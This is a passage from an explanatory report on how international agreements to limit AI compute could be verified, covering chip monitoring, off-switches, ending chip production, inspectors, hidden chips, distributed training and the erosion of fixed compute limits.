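| Harack and colleagues | Data centre computations, including at small sites | A data centre that both sides have verified | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on computations, within five years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Training above a threshold the parties choose | Physical access, and a trusted data centre for re-runs | Chip counts and cameras | Guarantee processors, in under two years |
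| Plan A | Model capability, under a ceiling both governments raise together | No trust between governments, but open research | Sales records and factory audits | Monitoring equipment, in one to two years |

None of these four depends on a particular number of FLOP. But the scope Baker and colleagues chose implies a rough scale, since 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

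### Monitor the chips, redesign them or stop making them

Supporters of network monitoring argue that states can begin with the chips they already have. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a design in which the only parts both sides must trust are simple analog components that they can inspect. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates recording evidence from evaluating it, so the parties could install taps first and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if those became practical. Businesses and hospitals could keep using AI in the meantime.

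The monitored chips would remain a danger if the agreement collapsed. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of questions for further research, cites Tom Davidson's objection that the plan adds "dry tinder". Data centres would keep growing while the rules kept them from certain research, and a state that left the agreement could turn all of them to that research at once. Kokotajlo answers that the parties should destroy the data centres built since the deal began, but a state that had just abandoned the deal would have little reason to destroy them unless forced. Larsen suggests a variant that mainly limits the amount of compute, which would also be easier to enforce.

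New chip features could let a chip record its own work more precisely than any outside device can measure it. A chip that needs a licence to run would also stop working at a hidden site that no inspector had found. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that a chip full of small security blocks could resist even sophisticated physical attacks, and that chipmakers could build the blocks from standard circuit components. But such features don't help with chips already sold. Whoever controls the licences could also shut down another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

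David Krueger, an AI researcher, proposes ending production of AI chips. In Canadian parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, he contrasted this with "a more complicated and less robust system of technical verification". Ending production would limit the number of chips whose computations verifiers have to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that satellites and electricity monitoring could confirm that a factory had shut down. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says inspectors could let factories stay open to make phone chips, which differ noticeably from AI chips.

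Krueger's essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) adds the civil liberties argument that governments may resort to watching everyone if dangerous AI becomes cheap to build. Dismantling the supply chain while chip production is concentrated would require them to watch only a few specialists and companies. Krueger would also remove existing chips, and governments would pay owners who handed over any that were unaccounted for.

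Krueger's argument is strongest for future chips. Governments would still have to find the millions already in use, then either collect them or monitor how they are used. He acknowledges that the plan becomes less effective as chips spread. The plan would also deprive people of many harmless uses of AI, so governments might find it harder to agree to the plan than to verify it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states could start verification without any new technology by placing inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could check the purpose of a computing job by questioning staff and reading work logs, code, messages and records of chip use. In response to worries about trade secrets, the article argues that rival states can already steal them. This argument is less reassuring for military work. A state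 determined to cheat could also falsify the company's logs, and inspectors would still need chip tracking to look for projects outside the companies they visited.

### Hidden chips and false labels

Every plan that leaves chips in use has to allow for undeclared hardware, because searches from outside become unreliable for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A tolerates an estimated 1.5 per cent of chips staying hidden because a project with less compute progresses more slowly. Larsen estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for larger cuts, an intelligence explosion using 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would be about 26 times slower than one using them all.

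However, the hidden project could get a head start by stealing the weights of a model trained at a monitored site, or by training on that model's outputs. Larsen lists both as areas that need more research, so the number of hidden chips alone isn't enough to estimate how far such a project could get.

A state could also do prohibited work on declared chips and label it as permitted work. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the declared use makes sense for the chips' owner. An AI company that reported using $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, for example, would deserve a closer look. A more plausible label would pass that test, so the verifier also has to compare the label with the work itself. One way would be to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only its declared program, but Baker and colleagues described this as an unsolved problem in 2025.

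### Runs spread over many sites

A developer that splits a run over many small sites makes each site harder to find and less suspicious. The main obstacle is the slow connections between sites. By 2026, developers had overcome it for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. They trained about 20 copies of the model separately and combined the updates every 30 steps, compressing each update 146-fold compared with 32-bit numbers. Each copy therefore sent about 2 GB every 30 steps. Sending uncompressed updates at every step would have taken about 4,400 times as much data.

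Covenant-72B is still well below the scale of the leading models. If it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 was, the parameter formula gives about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

Bandwidth limits would slow larger runs of this kind but might not stop them, because a state with enough chips or patience might accept the delay. With the same compression, each copy of a trillion-parameter model would have to send about 27 GB per update, which would take 46 minutes at 10 MB per second. If the chips needed five minutes of computing between updates, the run would take roughly ten times as long as without the limit.

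Baker and colleagues warn that training across thousands of consumer devices would undermine their technical layers, which focus on AI chips. They still expect people to be a useful source of information, because such a network would probably need many accomplices.

### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models. The time it takes to lose a factor of 10 is:

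time = halving time × log₂(10)

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months, or in 17 to 47 months across the range. A developer could then use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would need 10^26 today, so a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models over time.

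The estimate covers models released up to 2023, and progress may be faster now. If algorithmic efficiency were improving twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic's models overall, the limit would weaken by a factor of 10 in about 13 months. Larsen names the current rate of software progress as the main uncertainty in his estimate of how much AI development is slowed by compute limits.

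Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 320 H100s for 90 days, and that few chips would be easy to hide. Baker and colleagues think states probably can't hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and should use the time they gain to prepare defences against it. If states needed longer, they could also restrict chip production and perhaps the large experiments that researchers use to develop better algorithms.
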